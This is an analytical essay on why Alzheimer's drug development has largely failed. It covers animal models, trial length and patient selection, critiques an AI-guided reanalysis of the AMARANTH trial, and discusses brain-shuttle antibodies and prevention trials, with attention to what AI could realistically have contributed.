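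Scannell and Bosley suspect that good models fall out of use because they succeed. Models of stomach acid, for example, led to such good drugs that there was little reason to look for more, so research moved on to diseases with worse models. Alzheimer's would be one of those diseases. This is a hypothesis, though, and Scannell's 2012 paper gave other reasons for the decline in productivity, such as stricter regulation and competition from older drugs that are now cheap. The decline stopped around 2010, and productivity has been roughly flat since.

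Nobody knows how closely results in any Alzheimer's mouse correlate with results in people either. Scannell and colleagues say that telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take hundreds of drugs, and companies never test the drugs that failed in mice on people. So the theory explains why a poor model would do so much harm, but the evidence that the Alzheimer's models were poor comes from the drugs that passed them and then failed in people.

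This is discouraging for the use of AI to design drugs. If an AI had produced a thousand times more antibodies in 2005, researchers would still have tested them in the same mice. Scannell told Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that training AI on data from poor models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second." He is more hopeful about companies that first find a realistic test and then use AI to get more out of it.

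An AI used as a researcher might have built that better test. Scannell and colleagues describe how a better test helped with hepatitis C. Scientists couldn't usefully screen drugs that attack the virus directly until 1999, ten years after identifying it, when they got its genetic material to copy itself in cultured cells. Drugs that cure most patients followed within about 15 years. For Alzheimer's, a Harvard-led group reported in 2014 that it had grown human nerve cells in a gel and produced both plaques and tangles within months. A brilliant researcher might have done that sooner. But the hepatitis C virus copies itself in a dish much as it does in the liver, while Alzheimer's takes decades and affects a whole brain.

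Smarter researchers could also get more from bad models by combining them. Scannell now runs Etheros, a company developing drugs for brain diseases, and told Lubroth that models of these diseases are "typically wrong." He was persuaded to start the company by 12 studies of one group of compounds in macaques, rats, mice and pigs with very different brain and nerve injuries. All were positive, and he argues that the models are unlikely all to be wrong in the same way. The reasoning is sound, though he has a financial interest in it and the compounds have not yet been shown to work in patients. Combining models would also have helped less with amyloid drugs, because most of the mice used to test them were engineered with the same kind of mutation and so shared the same fault.

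Part of the problem was incentives rather than a lack of intelligence. Scannell found that people in the industry usually knew more than he did about their models' faults, but feared that admitting them would get their projects cut. Companies also had little reason to pay for better models, because a competitor could use the first trial results to identify their target and copy it. An AI adviser with no job to lose might have been more candid, but the company would still have needed a reason to act on its advice.

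### The argument over one-year trials

In a 2026 interview, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei answered that trials will be much faster once AI designs better drugs and suggested, for the sake of argument, that they will take one year.

Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make trials easier to run, replied to Amodei in Asimov Press. She argues that he confuses a drug's chance of success, which is now only about 10% for drugs entering human trials, with how long the trial takes. A company that is certain its drug works still has to find a thousand patients at ten hospitals and wait for the drug to affect them.

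Teslo also doubts that AI will get close to certainty without many more trials. AI systems for drug development learn mostly from cells and animals, which don't represent human biology well, and the data they lack come from giving drugs to people. The AI can therefore improve only as fast as trials produce data. She proposes running small early trials much faster. She points to Australia, where most of these trials need approval from an ethics committee but not from the national regulator. People in the industry told her that trials there start about twice as fast as in the US.

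The history of Alzheimer's drugs supports her on this point. Researchers had to learn from people, not mice, that bapineuzumab would cause dangerous swelling at useful doses and that lowering amyloid production with verubecestat wouldn't help patients.

Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. It has an unusually good animal model: rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone and respond to drugs much as women do. Phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates are in late-stage trials, which suggests that a good model isn't enough to make companies rush to develop drugs.

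Teslo blames the trials, which have to show that an osteoporosis drug prevents fractures. Even people at high risk don't break bones often, so Phase 3 trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. She also cites a 2015 study of cancer research in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumors. The FDA nearly always accepts short-term surrogate endpoints for blood cancers, and accepts them in about half of approvals for solid tumors. By the study's estimate, getting a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%.

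Osteoporosis is strong evidence that a high success rate doesn't make trials short, but weaker evidence about why companies stay away, because a new osteoporosis drug has to compete with effective, cheap, off-patent ones. Alzheimer's has no good older drugs to compete with. Companies spent an estimated $42.5 billion on human trials of Alzheimer's drugs despite how long the trials took, so it is hard to argue that slow trials scared investors away. Slow trials hurt Alzheimer's research mainly by delaying what researchers learned.

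### How a better drug could shorten its own trial

The best reply to Teslo is that success and speed are partly connected. A stronger effect is easier to detect, so a better drug can be tested on fewer patients. A drug with twice the effect needs roughly a quarter as many. Recruiting patients takes up more than half the time of a typical Phase 3 trial, so a trial that needs fewer can finish sooner.

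A trial can also detect a strong effect sooner. In Clarity AD, the placebo group worsened by 1.66 points on CDR-SB over 18 months, or about 0.55 points every six months if the decline was steady. People on a drug that stopped the disease completely would be about 0.55 points ahead of the placebo group after six months. People on lecanemab were only 0.45 points ahead after 18 months. A trial as large as Clarity AD could probably have detected the effect of a drug that stopped the disease in six months, so one year is a reasonable guess for how long a trial of that drug would take.

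Teslo accepts, in a footnote, that trials can stop early when a benefit is overwhelming, but says this is no general solution. Safety is one reason. For drugs that people take for years, international guidelines generally expect about 1,500 people to have received the drug, at least 100 of them for a year. A small, quick trial could prove the benefit and still miss a harm that affects one patient in 500. Trials that treat people before they have symptoms would also take much longer, because at first there is little decline to slow.

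Amodei's one-year trial would also come at the end of the search. To design a drug that stops Alzheimer's, an AI would first have to know which target to hit and at what stage of the disease. Researchers have learned most of what they know about that from trials of weaker drugs. If an AI could learn the target and stage from cells, genetics and existing patient data, the last trial might be the only slow step. But if it needed several rounds of testing in people, each round with a mediocre drug would take about as long as past trials did.

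Surrogate endpoints could speed up those earlier rounds. An amyloid scan can show that a drug is clearing plaque long before anyone can measure a difference in memory. In donanemab's Phase 3 trial, about a third of the treated patients with low or medium tau had cleared their plaques within six months. In the 2025 count by Cummings and colleagues, 27% of active Alzheimer's trials already had a biomarker among their main outcomes. *The roles of biomarkers in Alzheimer's disease clinical trials* (Cummings, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) lists markers of tau, inflammation and lost connections between cells as well as amyloid.

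The FDA first approved lecanemab in January 2023, based on amyloid removal in a Phase 2 trial whose results had been public since July 2018. If the agency had accepted amyloid removal as a surrogate then, patients might have had the drug about four years sooner.

But in 2018 the agency had good reason to refuse. If it had accepted lower amyloid production as proof of benefit, it might have approved verubecestat and semagacestat, neither of which helped patients. Plaque removal on a scan now looks like a better surrogate, but researchers know this largely because lecanemab and donanemab went through full-length trials that also measured memory and daily function.

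AI could help find promising surrogates by comparing data across many trials. Teslo thinks the harder part is getting companies to share those data and regulators to accept the result. For osteoporosis, getting bone density accepted in place of fractures took 12 years, even though the science was not the obstacle.

Researchers still don't know which marker to trust for tau. Gosuranemab bound tau in the spinal fluid without helping patients, and it isn't yet clear whether diranersen's effect on tau markers means it slows the disease.

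## The view that trials enrolled the wrong mix of patients

A trial can miss a useful drug if many of its participants could never have benefited from it. Some may not have the disease. Others may have additional brain diseases that the drug doesn't treat, or may decline too slowly for the drug to make a visible difference in 18 months. A trial's result is an average over all participants, so some of the failed drugs may have worked for some patients. If so, AI could have helped a great deal, because even fairly simple AI is good at sorting people by patterns in their data.

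### What autopsies and scans show

Autopsies show that 15% to 30% of people diagnosed with Alzheimer's from their symptoms do not have it, according to *Posterior cortical atrophy and logopenic variant primary progressive aphasia are more specific*. Mistakes are most common early on. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* compared diagnoses with later autopsies. Of 621 people diagnosed with Alzheimer's when their symptoms were very mild, 123 (20%) did not have it, compared with 12% of people diagnosed at the mild dementia stage. The error rate at the time of diagnosis was probably higher, because some people develop Alzheimer's between diagnosis and death. Diagnosis from symptoms alone therefore became less reliable as trials moved to patients with milder symptoms.

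Having several brain diseases at once is even more common. *Association of TDP-43 proteinopathy, cerebral amyloid angiopathy, and Lewy bodies with cognitive* covers 436 people whose autopsies did show Alzheimer's. Of these, 78% also had at least one of three other conditions: Lewy bodies (protein clumps that also occur in Parkinson's disease), deposits of the protein TDP-43, or amyloid in the walls of the brain's blood vessels. More than a third had at least two of them. The amyloid in blood vessels is closely related to Alzheimer's, so the 78% somewhat overstates how many people had a separate disease.

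*Research on the care of people with dementia in acute care hospital* describes another group of about 1,000 people, in whom autopsies found 236 different combinations of brain disease. Only 9% had Alzheimer's changes and nothing else. But these people died at about 90 on average, and most trial participants are in their early seventies, so mixed disease is probably less common in trials. Still, a drug that cleared every plaque would leave Lewy bodies and TDP-43 in place, and patients who had them could keep declining.

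Patients with confirmed amyloid also decline at very different speeds. *Randomized Trial of Verubecestat for Prodromal Alzheimer's Disease* (Egan, Kost and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in people with memory problems and positive amyloid scans. In the placebo group, 19.3 people per 100 person-years progressed to dementia. At that rate, only about a third would develop dementia within two years. Tau scans account for some of the variation. In donanemab's Phase 3 trial, people on placebo with low or medium tau worsened by about 1.9 points on CDR-SB, compared with 2.42 for the whole placebo group.

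### What went wrong with bapineuzumab

People often cite bapineuzumab as a drug that may have failed because patients were misdiagnosed. *Two Phase 3 Trials of Bapineuzumab in Mild-to-Moderate Alzheimer's Disease* (Salloway, Sperling and colleagues, 2014) describes two trials that ran side by side from December 2007 to mid-2012. One enrolled 1,121 carriers of the APOE-e4 gene variant, and the other 1,331 non-carriers. Doctors selected patients using the 1984 symptom criteria, a short cognitive test and an MRI scan, which can show a stroke or brain shrinkage but not plaques. Patients then received an infusion of the drug or a placebo every 13 weeks and had a final assessment at week 78.

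Some participants also had amyloid scans, which didn't affect whether they could enroll. Of those scanned, 36.1% of noncarriers and 6.5% of carriers had too little amyloid to count as positive. The 36.1% figure is approximate because it seems to come from about 60 people.

The noncarrier trial began with doses of 0.5, 1 and 2 milligrams per kilogram. The sponsor dropped the highest dose early on because too many patients developed brain swelling with symptoms. Carriers are more prone to swelling, so they received only the lowest dose, and 15% of those treated still had swelling.

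Neither trial found a benefit on its main endpoints. On a 70-point thinking test, carriers worsened by 8.5 points on the drug and 8.7 on placebo. Noncarriers worsened by 7.1 points on the low dose, 7.8 on the middle dose and 7.4 on placebo. The companies then ended two more Phase 3 trials early, and *Bapineuzumab for mild to moderate Alzheimer’s disease in two global, randomized, phase* reports that those trials found no benefit either.

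Misdiagnosis might have hidden a modest benefit in noncarriers, but it can't explain the result in carriers, nearly all of whom had amyloid. On CDR-SB, the plausible range for carriers ran from a benefit of 0.2 points to a harm of 0.6, which rules out a benefit as large as lecanemab's 0.45. The noncarrier trial was less precise. Its range for the low dose ran from a benefit of 0.5 points to a harm of 0.5, so it could have missed a benefit as large as lecanemab's even if every patient had had amyloid.

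A better explanation is that the doses were too low. Over 71 weeks, amyloid increased in carriers on placebo and stayed about level in those on bapineuzumab, so the drug seems to have stopped plaques from building up without clearing them. Salloway and colleagues also suggest that treatment came too late, or that amyloid was the wrong target. Scanning everyone before enrollment would have given a clearer answer about noncarriers, but it wouldn't have made higher doses safe.

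### When scans and blood tests became usable

In 2007 it was hard to use amyloid scans to select patients for a large trial. The best tracer available, Pittsburgh compound B, contains a form of carbon that loses half its radioactivity every 20 minutes, so a hospital needed its own particle accelerator to make the tracer. Later tracers used a form of fluorine that lasts more than five times as long, which gave manufacturers time to deliver them. The FDA approved the first of these, florbetapir, in April 2012, just as the bapineuzumab trials were ending.

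Companies adopted the scans quickly. The trial that Egan and colleagues describe began in November 2013 and required a positive scan. AMARANTH, a trial of a similar drug called lanabecestat, began enrolling in December 2014 and accepted either a scan or a spinal fluid test, according to Alzforum's *Lanabecestat*. Researchers had known since the 1990s that amyloid levels in spinal fluid tend to be low in people with Alzheimer's, but results varied between laboratories, and many patients dislike having a needle in the spine.

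Blood tests came later. In 2021, Eli Lilly began a trial of donanemab in people without symptoms, using a blood test to select participants. The FDA did not clear a blood test for diagnosis until 2025.

Most of the drugs failed even in trials that confirmed patients had amyloid, including solanezumab's third Phase 3 trial, Egan and colleagues' verubecestat trial and AMARANTH.

### How a mixed group makes a trial bigger

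A standard formula gives the number of patients a trial needs in order to compare the average scores of two equal groups:

n = 2 × (a + b)² × (s ÷ d)²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, d is the difference the trial should be able to detect, and s is the standard deviation of patients' changes in score. The values of a and b depend on how much risk of error is acceptable. For a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none and a 90% chance of detecting a real one, a is 1.96 and b is 1.28, so n is about 21 × (s ÷ d)².

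The verubecestat trial's planners expected the placebo group to worsen by 1.8 points on CDR-SB over two years, and hoped the drug would slow this by 35%, or about 0.64 points. The table starts from that benefit and assumes a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Patient numbers are rounded.

| Trial | Average benefit | Standard deviation | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient can benefit | 0.64 | 2.5 | 320 |
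| Scores are noisier | 0.64 | 3.0 | 460 |
| 30% of patients can't benefit | 0.45 | 2.5 | 650 |
| Both problems | 0.45 | 3.0 | 940 |

If 30% of patients can't benefit, the average benefit falls by 30%, but the trial needs about twice as many people because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Noisier scores, perhaps because doctors rate the same patient differently, raise the number needed by another 44%. The first row's 320 is close to what the planners chose, once dropouts are included. They allowed for a quarter of patients dropping out, which would raise 320 to about 430, and they planned for 450.

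A large trial can still succeed if some participants have no amyloid. In Clarity AD, lecanemab's benefit was 0.45 points, with a margin of error of about 0.22. If 30% of the participants had had no amyloid, the expected benefit would have been about 0.32 points, still above the margin. Assuming the true benefit is what the trial found, lecanemab would then have had roughly an 80% chance of succeeding without amyloid scans.

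The formula also implies that trials should generally avoid slow decliners, because a drug that slows everyone's decline by 30% saves more points in people who are declining quickly. Enrolling slow decliners makes sense only if the drug works much better in them than in everyone else.

### The lanabecestat reanalysis

Researchers from Cambridge University and AstraZeneca claimed in *Nature Communications* in July 2025 that AMARANTH, a trial of lanabecestat, had enrolled the wrong mix of patients. Lanabecestat, like verubecestat, blocks the enzyme BACE. AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly had stopped the trial in 2018 because the drug lowered amyloid without helping patients. In *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency in the AMARANTH Alzheimer's Disease*, Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025) used a machine-learning model to sort the trial's patients by their condition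 before treatment.

The model has three inputs: amyloid on a scan, APOE-e4, and the density of brain tissue in the memory regions. Its training data came from 256 volunteers in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running research study. Of these, 100 had stayed well for at least four years and 156 had received a dementia diagnosis at some point. Training produced a typical profile for each group and a weight for each input, with about half the weight going to amyloid. The model scores a new patient by how far they are from the healthy profile in the direction of the declining one. In cross-validation, which tests a model on people left out of its training, it put 91% of them in the right group.

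Vaghari and colleagues used the scores to divide AMARANTH's patients into slow and rapid progressors. In the slow group, people on the 50 mg dose worsened by an average of 1.03 points on CDR-SB over two years, compared with 2.21 on placebo. The paper reports this as 46% slower decline, although 1.03 is 53% lower than 2.21. The rapid group did not benefit. The researchers calculate that a new trial would need 82 patients per arm if it enrolled only slow progressors, compared with 762 if it enrolled everyone.

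The 762 is right only for a test that can detect benefit but not harm, while the 82 is for a test that can detect either. Calculated the same way as the 82, the larger number would be about 935, so correcting the mistake slightly increases the claimed reduction.

The bigger problem with the figure of 82 patients per arm is that it assumes the true effect is as large as the observed one. The published statistics imply that the observed effect came from only about 46 patients per arm, and a benefit that stands out in one small subgroup usually shrinks when retested. If the true effect were half as large, the trial would need about 330 patients per arm. Wessels, Tariot and colleagues (2020) report in *Efficacy and Safety of Lanabecestat for Treatment of Early and Mild Alzheimer* that AMARANTH screened 6,871 people to enroll 2,218. Most of those enrolled were rapid progressors, so filling even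 164 places with slow progressors could also take more than 1,000 screenings.

This is a post hoc analysis, but it is better than many. The researchers built the model from other people's data, so they didn't choose the groups to favor the drug. They also found some statistical evidence that the drug's effect differed between the two groups.

But two doses, two groups of patients and two scales allow eight comparisons, and only one showed a clear benefit. If the eight comparisons were independent, a useless drug would produce a result at least that striking about one time in eight. On AMARANTH's main endpoint, a different thinking test, the benefit in the slow group could easily have been chance (p = 0.37). It is also unclear whether the model predicted how fast patients would decline, because on placebo the "slow" and "rapid" groups did not differ significantly in how fast their CDR-SB scores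 worsened.

Vaghari and colleagues also found that 60% of slow progressors on placebo had moved into the rapid group after two years, compared with 33% of those on the higher dose. But the drug lowers amyloid, which makes up about half of the model's weighting, so it could have kept people in the slow group without helping their memory.

Results from similar drugs make the claim harder to believe. If blocking BACE helps people at an early stage, the verubecestat trial should have shown it, since its patients had amyloid but not yet dementia. Those on the higher dose worsened by 2.02 points on CDR-SB, compared with 1.58 on placebo. *Cognitive Outcomes in Trials of Two BACE Inhibitors in Alzheimer's Disease* (Wessels, Lines and colleagues, 2020) reports that lanabecestat itself worsened scores on several memory and thinking tests in AMARANTH, although verbal fluency improved. A large benefit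 confined to one subgroup is possible, but it would need strong evidence.

No one appears to have replicated the finding. *Turning failure into success* (Abbracchio and Damiani, 2026) describes itself as a reanalysis of AMARANTH that found a subgroup with slower decline, but it used simulated patients. Its method divided them mainly by sex and ethnicity. GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, then suggested that hormonal history might help explain the all-female group, although the data contained no hormonal information. Researchers could attempt a real replication by applying the Cambridge model, with its cutoffs unchanged, to verubecestat patients who had the necessary scans.

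### What AI could have done before and after the scans

An AI reader in 1995 could have learned from autopsies that many people in any Alzheimer's trial wouldn't have the disease, and could have recommended larger trials. It might also have noticed that a genetic test could provide some of the same information as an amyloid scan. Researchers had linked APOE-e4 to Alzheimer's in 1993, and in the later bapineuzumab trials about 94% of scanned carriers had amyloid, compared with 64% of noncarriers. Enrolling only carriers would have excluded most of the misdiagnosed patients, but carriers have a higher risk of brain swelling, and the results might not have applied to noncarriers. A good human statistician could also have suggested larger trials and genetic testing.

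No AI reader could have picked out the remaining misdiagnosed patients without scans or blood tests, and the Cambridge model also depended on measurements that took years to collect. Its type of algorithm dates from 2009, but its training data required florbetapir scans followed by at least four years of check-ups. ADNI began using florbetapir in 2010, so no one could have had that data before 2014, the year AMARANTH started enrolling.

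AI now has more data to learn from, especially about people with several brain diseases. Doctors can test spinal fluid for the misfolded protein in Lewy bodies, and Verbel, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Lewy Body copathology in early AD clinical trial population demonstrates*, describe using such a test on stored samples from trials of another BACE drug. *Development and validation of interpretable multidomain models for multi‐pathology prediction in Alzheimer's*, from November 2026, presents models meant to predict which combination of diseases a person has. Training such models requires matching records made during people's lives with their autopsies, so the data accumulate slowly.

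If such models become accurate, companies could keep people with Lewy bodies out of amyloid trials or give them a second drug as well. In the example above, excluding the 30% who couldn't benefit cut the trial from 650 patients per group to 320. But the smaller trial is large enough only if the drug helps the other 70%, and no method of choosing patients can make an ineffective drug work.

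## The view that the biology itself sets the limit

People who already have symptoms when they join an Alzheimer's trial have usually had the disease for a decade or more. By then tau is spreading and many nerve cells are dead. On this view, better targets, mouse models or patient selection would have led to more drugs like lecanemab, but no amount of intelligence could have produced a strong treatment for people who were already ill. At best a drug could stop further decline, which would prevent only a point or two of worsening on the CDR-SB scale over 18 months.

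### What has happened by the time symptoms appear

The estimates given earlier for the length of the presymptomatic stage range from 7 to 20 years. *Change in Digital Cognitive Test Performance between Solanezumab and Placebo Groups* cites models in which dementia follows up to 30 years after the stage begins. The estimates differ partly because they start at different points (the first trace of amyloid or the first positive scan) and end at different points (the first symptoms or dementia). Even during this stage, scores on sensitive tests gradually decline.

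In 1996 Teresa Gómez-Isla and colleagues in Boston counted nerve cells in the entorhinal cortex, a small memory region where tangles appear early. People who had died with very mild Alzheimer's had about a third fewer cells there than healthy people, and 60% fewer in one layer. In severe cases, about 90% of the cells in that layer were gone. The study covered only ten patients, but normal aging could not explain the losses, because healthy people up to age 90 showed almost none. The retired bookkeeper described earlier, with a CDR-SB score of 3, would count as a very mild case.

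The brain doesn't replace these cells. In 2006 a Swedish group used carbon from nuclear bomb tests to date nerve cells in the brain's outer layer, and found they were as old as the person. Researchers still disagree about whether adults grow a few new cells in the hippocampus, a memory region. Even if they do, new cells would not bring back the connections that held a patient's memories.

Tau may also keep spreading independently of amyloid. Misfolded tau can make normal tau misfold, so each clump can seed others. Georg Meisl and colleagues at Cambridge estimated in 2021 that once tau is established in the outer brain, the number of these seeds doubles about every five years, mainly because they multiply within each region rather than arriving from elsewhere. If so, this would help explain why antibodies meant to catch tau between cells did so little. It would also explain why removing amyloid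 after tau has spread slows the disease without stopping it.

Trial results partly support this. Alzforum's *And Then There Were Three* reports that people with fewer tangles benefited most from donanemab. Their decline slowed by a larger percentage, but the number of points saved on CDR-SB seems to have been about the same in people with high tau. In the trial's three-year extension, starting donanemab early cut the risk of progression by 27% compared with starting late, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2025). If that count includes the first 18 months, when the late starters were on placebo, much of the 27% reflects the original trial's result.

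### Why patients might still be treatable

Some symptoms probably come from nerve cells that are sick rather than dead. In 2005 Karen Ashe's group reported on mice with an added human tau gene that the researchers could turn down. When they did so after the mice had lost memory and nerve cells, memory improved and cell loss stopped, although tangles kept forming. But these mice made far too much of a mutant tau, so turning the gene down removed the cause of their illness more completely than any current drug could in a person.

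The nearest human test is the trial of diranersen, a drug that makes cells produce less tau. Volpe reports that the gap between the 60 mg group and the original placebo group on a common test of thinking reached 54% at 96 weeks. Treated patients still got worse, and the trial missed its main endpoint. But if Phase 3 confirms even half of that effect, patients with symptoms would have more to gain than the results for amyloid drugs suggest.

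The amyloid antibodies are also a poor measure of what is possible, because very little of each dose gets into the brain.

### How a shuttle gets an antibody into the brain

In most of the body, large molecules can leak out of small blood vessels, but the cells lining the brain's vessels fit together so tightly that almost no antibody gets between them. Because of this blood-brain barrier, only 0.1% to 0.2% of an antibody reaches the brain or spinal fluid, by Lannfelt's estimate.

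Most of the antibody that reaches the brain seems to enter the fluid around it, move over the surface and then follow the larger blood vessels inward. In many patients, the walls of those vessels contain amyloid. The antibody attacks it there, and the vessels become inflamed and leak, which shows up on scans as swelling or small bleeds. A higher dose puts more antibody into the brain but also into the vessel walls.

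Brain tissue from people who took aducanumab fits this account. Alzforum's *Roche Spells Out Phase Three Plans for Trontinemab* (2025) reports that Baayla Boon of the Mayo Clinic examined the brains of four treated patients and found the top layer of the frontal cortex almost free of plaque. Plaque remained in deeper layers, even in the two people whose scans had counted as negative. The sample is small, and because aducanumab worked slowly, other antibodies may reach deeper.

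A shuttle uses a route that the brain already has for iron. Iron travels in the blood attached to a protein called transferrin, and cells in the vessel wall have transferrin receptors on the side facing the blood. When a receptor moves into the cell, it takes along whatever is attached to it, and some of it comes out on the brain side. An antibody with an extra piece that sticks to the receptor can cross the same way. It enters through the smallest vessels, which have less amyloid in their walls, and many researchers think this is why it causes less swelling.

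### From gantenerumab to trontinemab

Roche's gantenerumab is an ordinary amyloid antibody that failed twice. The company first tried low doses, 105 or 225 mg, in people with symptoms. One Phase 3 trial looked unlikely to succeed at its interim analysis. Roche then turned a second trial into a study in which everyone got the drug (Neve, Das and colleagues, 2024, *Long-Term Safety of Gantenerumab in Participants with Alzheimer's Disease*). Two larger trials, GRADUATE I and II, enrolled almost 2,000 people in total, used higher doses and reported results in late 2022. On the CDR-SB scale, treated patients worsened by 0.31 points less than the placebo group in one trial and 0.19 points less in the other, and either difference could have been due to chance.

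Roche then added a shuttle to the same antibody to make trontinemab, which has two arms that bind amyloid and one fragment that binds the transferrin receptor. Alzforum reports that the shuttle delivered about eight times more antibody in Phase 1. The table compares the GRADUATE trials with the higher dose in trontinemab's first trial in patients.

| | Gantenerumab | Trontinemab |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 510 mg every two weeks | 3.6 mg per kg every four weeks (about 250 mg for a 70 kg person) |
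| Negative amyloid scan | About 27% after 116 weeks | 91% after 28 weeks |
| Brain swelling | 25% | About 1%, with placebo patients included |
| Effect on decline | None established | Not yet known |

*Roche Unveils PrevenTRON, a Phase 3 Prevention Trial of Trontinemab* (Meglio, 2026) reports that the 91% was 49 of 54 people, and that 39 of the 54 had almost no amyloid left. At half the dose, 65% had a negative scan. *Long-term Phase Ib/IIa data and prevention trial design for trontinemab* (Alzheimer Europe, 2026) adds that the reductions lasted through a one-year extension. The drug also cleared plaque from deep regions such as the hippocampus.

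Across both doses, 4 of 149 people had swelling, but the 149 include people on placebo, because Roche had not yet revealed who was taking it. At the higher dose, a quarter of the group was on placebo. If the same share applied to all 149 and every case was in a treated person, the rate among treated people would be about 3.6%, still far below the 13% for lecanemab and 24% for donanemab. Roche had not picked people at low risk of swelling, since two-thirds of the higher-dose group carried APOE-e4, a gene variant that raises the risk.

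The drug still carries risks. A woman in the lower-dose group, who had signs of earlier bleeding and of amyloid in her blood vessels, died of a large brain bleed. Nearly half of the participants had a reaction to an infusion, usually the first. Anemia occurred in 10% of the higher-dose group and 18% of the lower-dose group, which is a concern because developing red blood cells also carry the transferrin receptor.

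None of this shows that trontinemab helps patients think more clearly. Two Phase 3 trials, TRONTIER 1 and 2, are testing whether it does, each in 800 people over 18 months with CDR-SB as the endpoint, and should finish in 2028. They are also the best test so far of whether biology sets the limit. Lecanemab and donanemab may have helped only a little because patients started too late, or because the drugs worked slowly and left plaque behind. If trontinemab clears nearly all plaque within six months and patients decline only 30% more slowly, late treatment will be the likelier explanation. If they decline 60% more slowly, much of the limit blamed on biology came from getting too little drug into the brain.

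### Trials in people without symptoms

If the damage done before symptoms appear is the obstacle, drugs should work better in people who still feel well. Several trials have tested this or are testing it now.

| Trial | Drug | People without symptoms | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | Solanezumab | 1,169 | No benefit |
| DIAN-TU extension | Gantenerumab | 53 | Possible delay in the 22 treated longest |
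| AHEAD 3-45 | Lecanemab | About 1,400 | Full results due no earlier than late 2028 |
| TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 | Donanemab | 2,996 | Due to finish in November 2027 |
| PrevenTRON | Trontinemab | About 1,600 planned | Recruiting |

A4 was the first of these trials in people without an inherited mutation. *Scalable Markers for Early Cognitive Decline* describes how researchers prescreened 6,763 people aged 65 to 85 and scanned 4,486 of them to find enough with amyloid. They gave 578 people solanezumab and 591 a placebo for 240 weeks, or about four and a half years. The treated group did 0.3 points worse on the main thinking test, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). *Amyloid antibody therapy for early-stage Alzheimer's disease* reports that amyloid rose by 11.6 points on the standard scan scale in people on the drug and 19.3 in those on placebo. Solanezumab binds loose amyloid fragments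 rather than plaques. A4 is therefore good evidence that modestly slowing the build-up doesn't help within five years, but it provides little evidence on whether clearing plaque early would help.

Gantenerumab did clear plaque in the DIAN-TU trial. The trial enrolled members of families with inherited Alzheimer's, from 15 years before their expected age of onset to 10 years after it. The first part, which began in 2012, compared gantenerumab with placebo and found no clear benefit to thinking. In the extension, 73 people knowingly took the drug, at up to 1,500 mg every two weeks. HealthDay's *Long-Term Gantenerumab May Slow Decline in Dominantly Inherited Alzheimer Disease* reports that the extension was meant to last three years, but the researchers stopped it early because gantenerumab no longer had a path to approval.

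In *Delaying symptom onset in Dominantly Inherited Alzheimer's Disease*, Bateman, Li and colleagues (2025) compared treated people with participants who had taken placebo and not joined the extension, and with similar people from outside the trial. They measured the effect as a hazard ratio, where 1 means the two groups worsened at the same rate and 0.5 means the treated group worsened at half the rate.

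| Group | Measure | Hazard ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 53 without symptoms at the start | First worsening on the overall CDR rating | 1.00 | 0.47 to 2.14 |
| All 53 | Repeated worsening on CDR-SB | 0.76 | 0.45 to 1.29 |
| 22 treated longest (8 years on average) | First worsening on the overall CDR rating | 0.50 | 0.17 to 1.47 |
| 22 treated longest | Repeated worsening on CDR-SB | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.99 |

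Only the last range excludes no effect, and it does so narrowly. In the group of 22, dementia symptoms began three to six years later on average than in the comparison groups. That would be a bigger benefit than any drug has shown in people with symptoms. But the group was very small, and people who were declining may have been less willing to join the extension, which would make the drug look better than it is.

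pharmaphorum's *Gantenerumab 'shows sign of preventing Alzheimer's dementia'* says that the drug cut the risk of symptoms from 100% to about 50%. That reading is wrong, because a hazard ratio of 0.5 describes how fast people fell ill during the study, and all of them could still fall ill later. Bateman himself told Clinical Trials Arena's *Roche Alzheimer drug could prevent onset* that they might stay free of symptoms for "maybe a few years or maybe decades." Most have since started taking lecanemab, according to *Brain Health (2025)*, so the researchers can keep following them.

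Another trial in inherited Alzheimer's tested the antibody crenezumab for at least five years in 169 members of a large Colombian family who carried the mutation but had no symptoms. The results, reported in 2022, showed no significant benefit, but crenezumab removes little plaque.

Two large trials of approved antibodies should provide better evidence. AHEAD 3-45 began in 2020 and gives people aged 55 to 80 lecanemab or a placebo for 216 weeks. It mainly measures thinking in participants with high amyloid, and whether amyloid stops building up in those with less. The last participants joined in late 2024. TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 began in August 2021 and can follow people for up to 332 weeks, or more than six years. It was still under way in September 2026, when it featured in Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026). Its registry entry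 also describes a one-year addendum to test the safety of a different way of raising the dose in about 800 more people.

PrevenTRON will use a blood test to find people at high risk and record how long they go before they first show impairment. Dementia Community's *English NHS Trust opens UK recruitment for the PrevenTRON study* says results are expected in 2028. That seems very early for a trial still recruiting healthy people in October 2026, and the date may come from a mix-up with the TRONTIER trials.

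### How long it takes to observe prevention

A prevention trial of this kind has to wait until enough people get worse. For the same error risks as in the earlier calculation of patient numbers, a standard formula gives the number of people who have to worsen, in both groups together:

events = 42 ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio the trial should be able to detect, and ln is the natural logarithm. A trial needs about 330 events to detect a hazard ratio of 0.7, but only 88 to detect one of 0.5. The table shows how long a trial of 1,600 people would take to reach those numbers if everyone joined on the same day and the drug worked at once.

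| Share of placebo group worsening each year | Hazard ratio 0.7 | Hazard ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1% | 27 years | 7.5 years |

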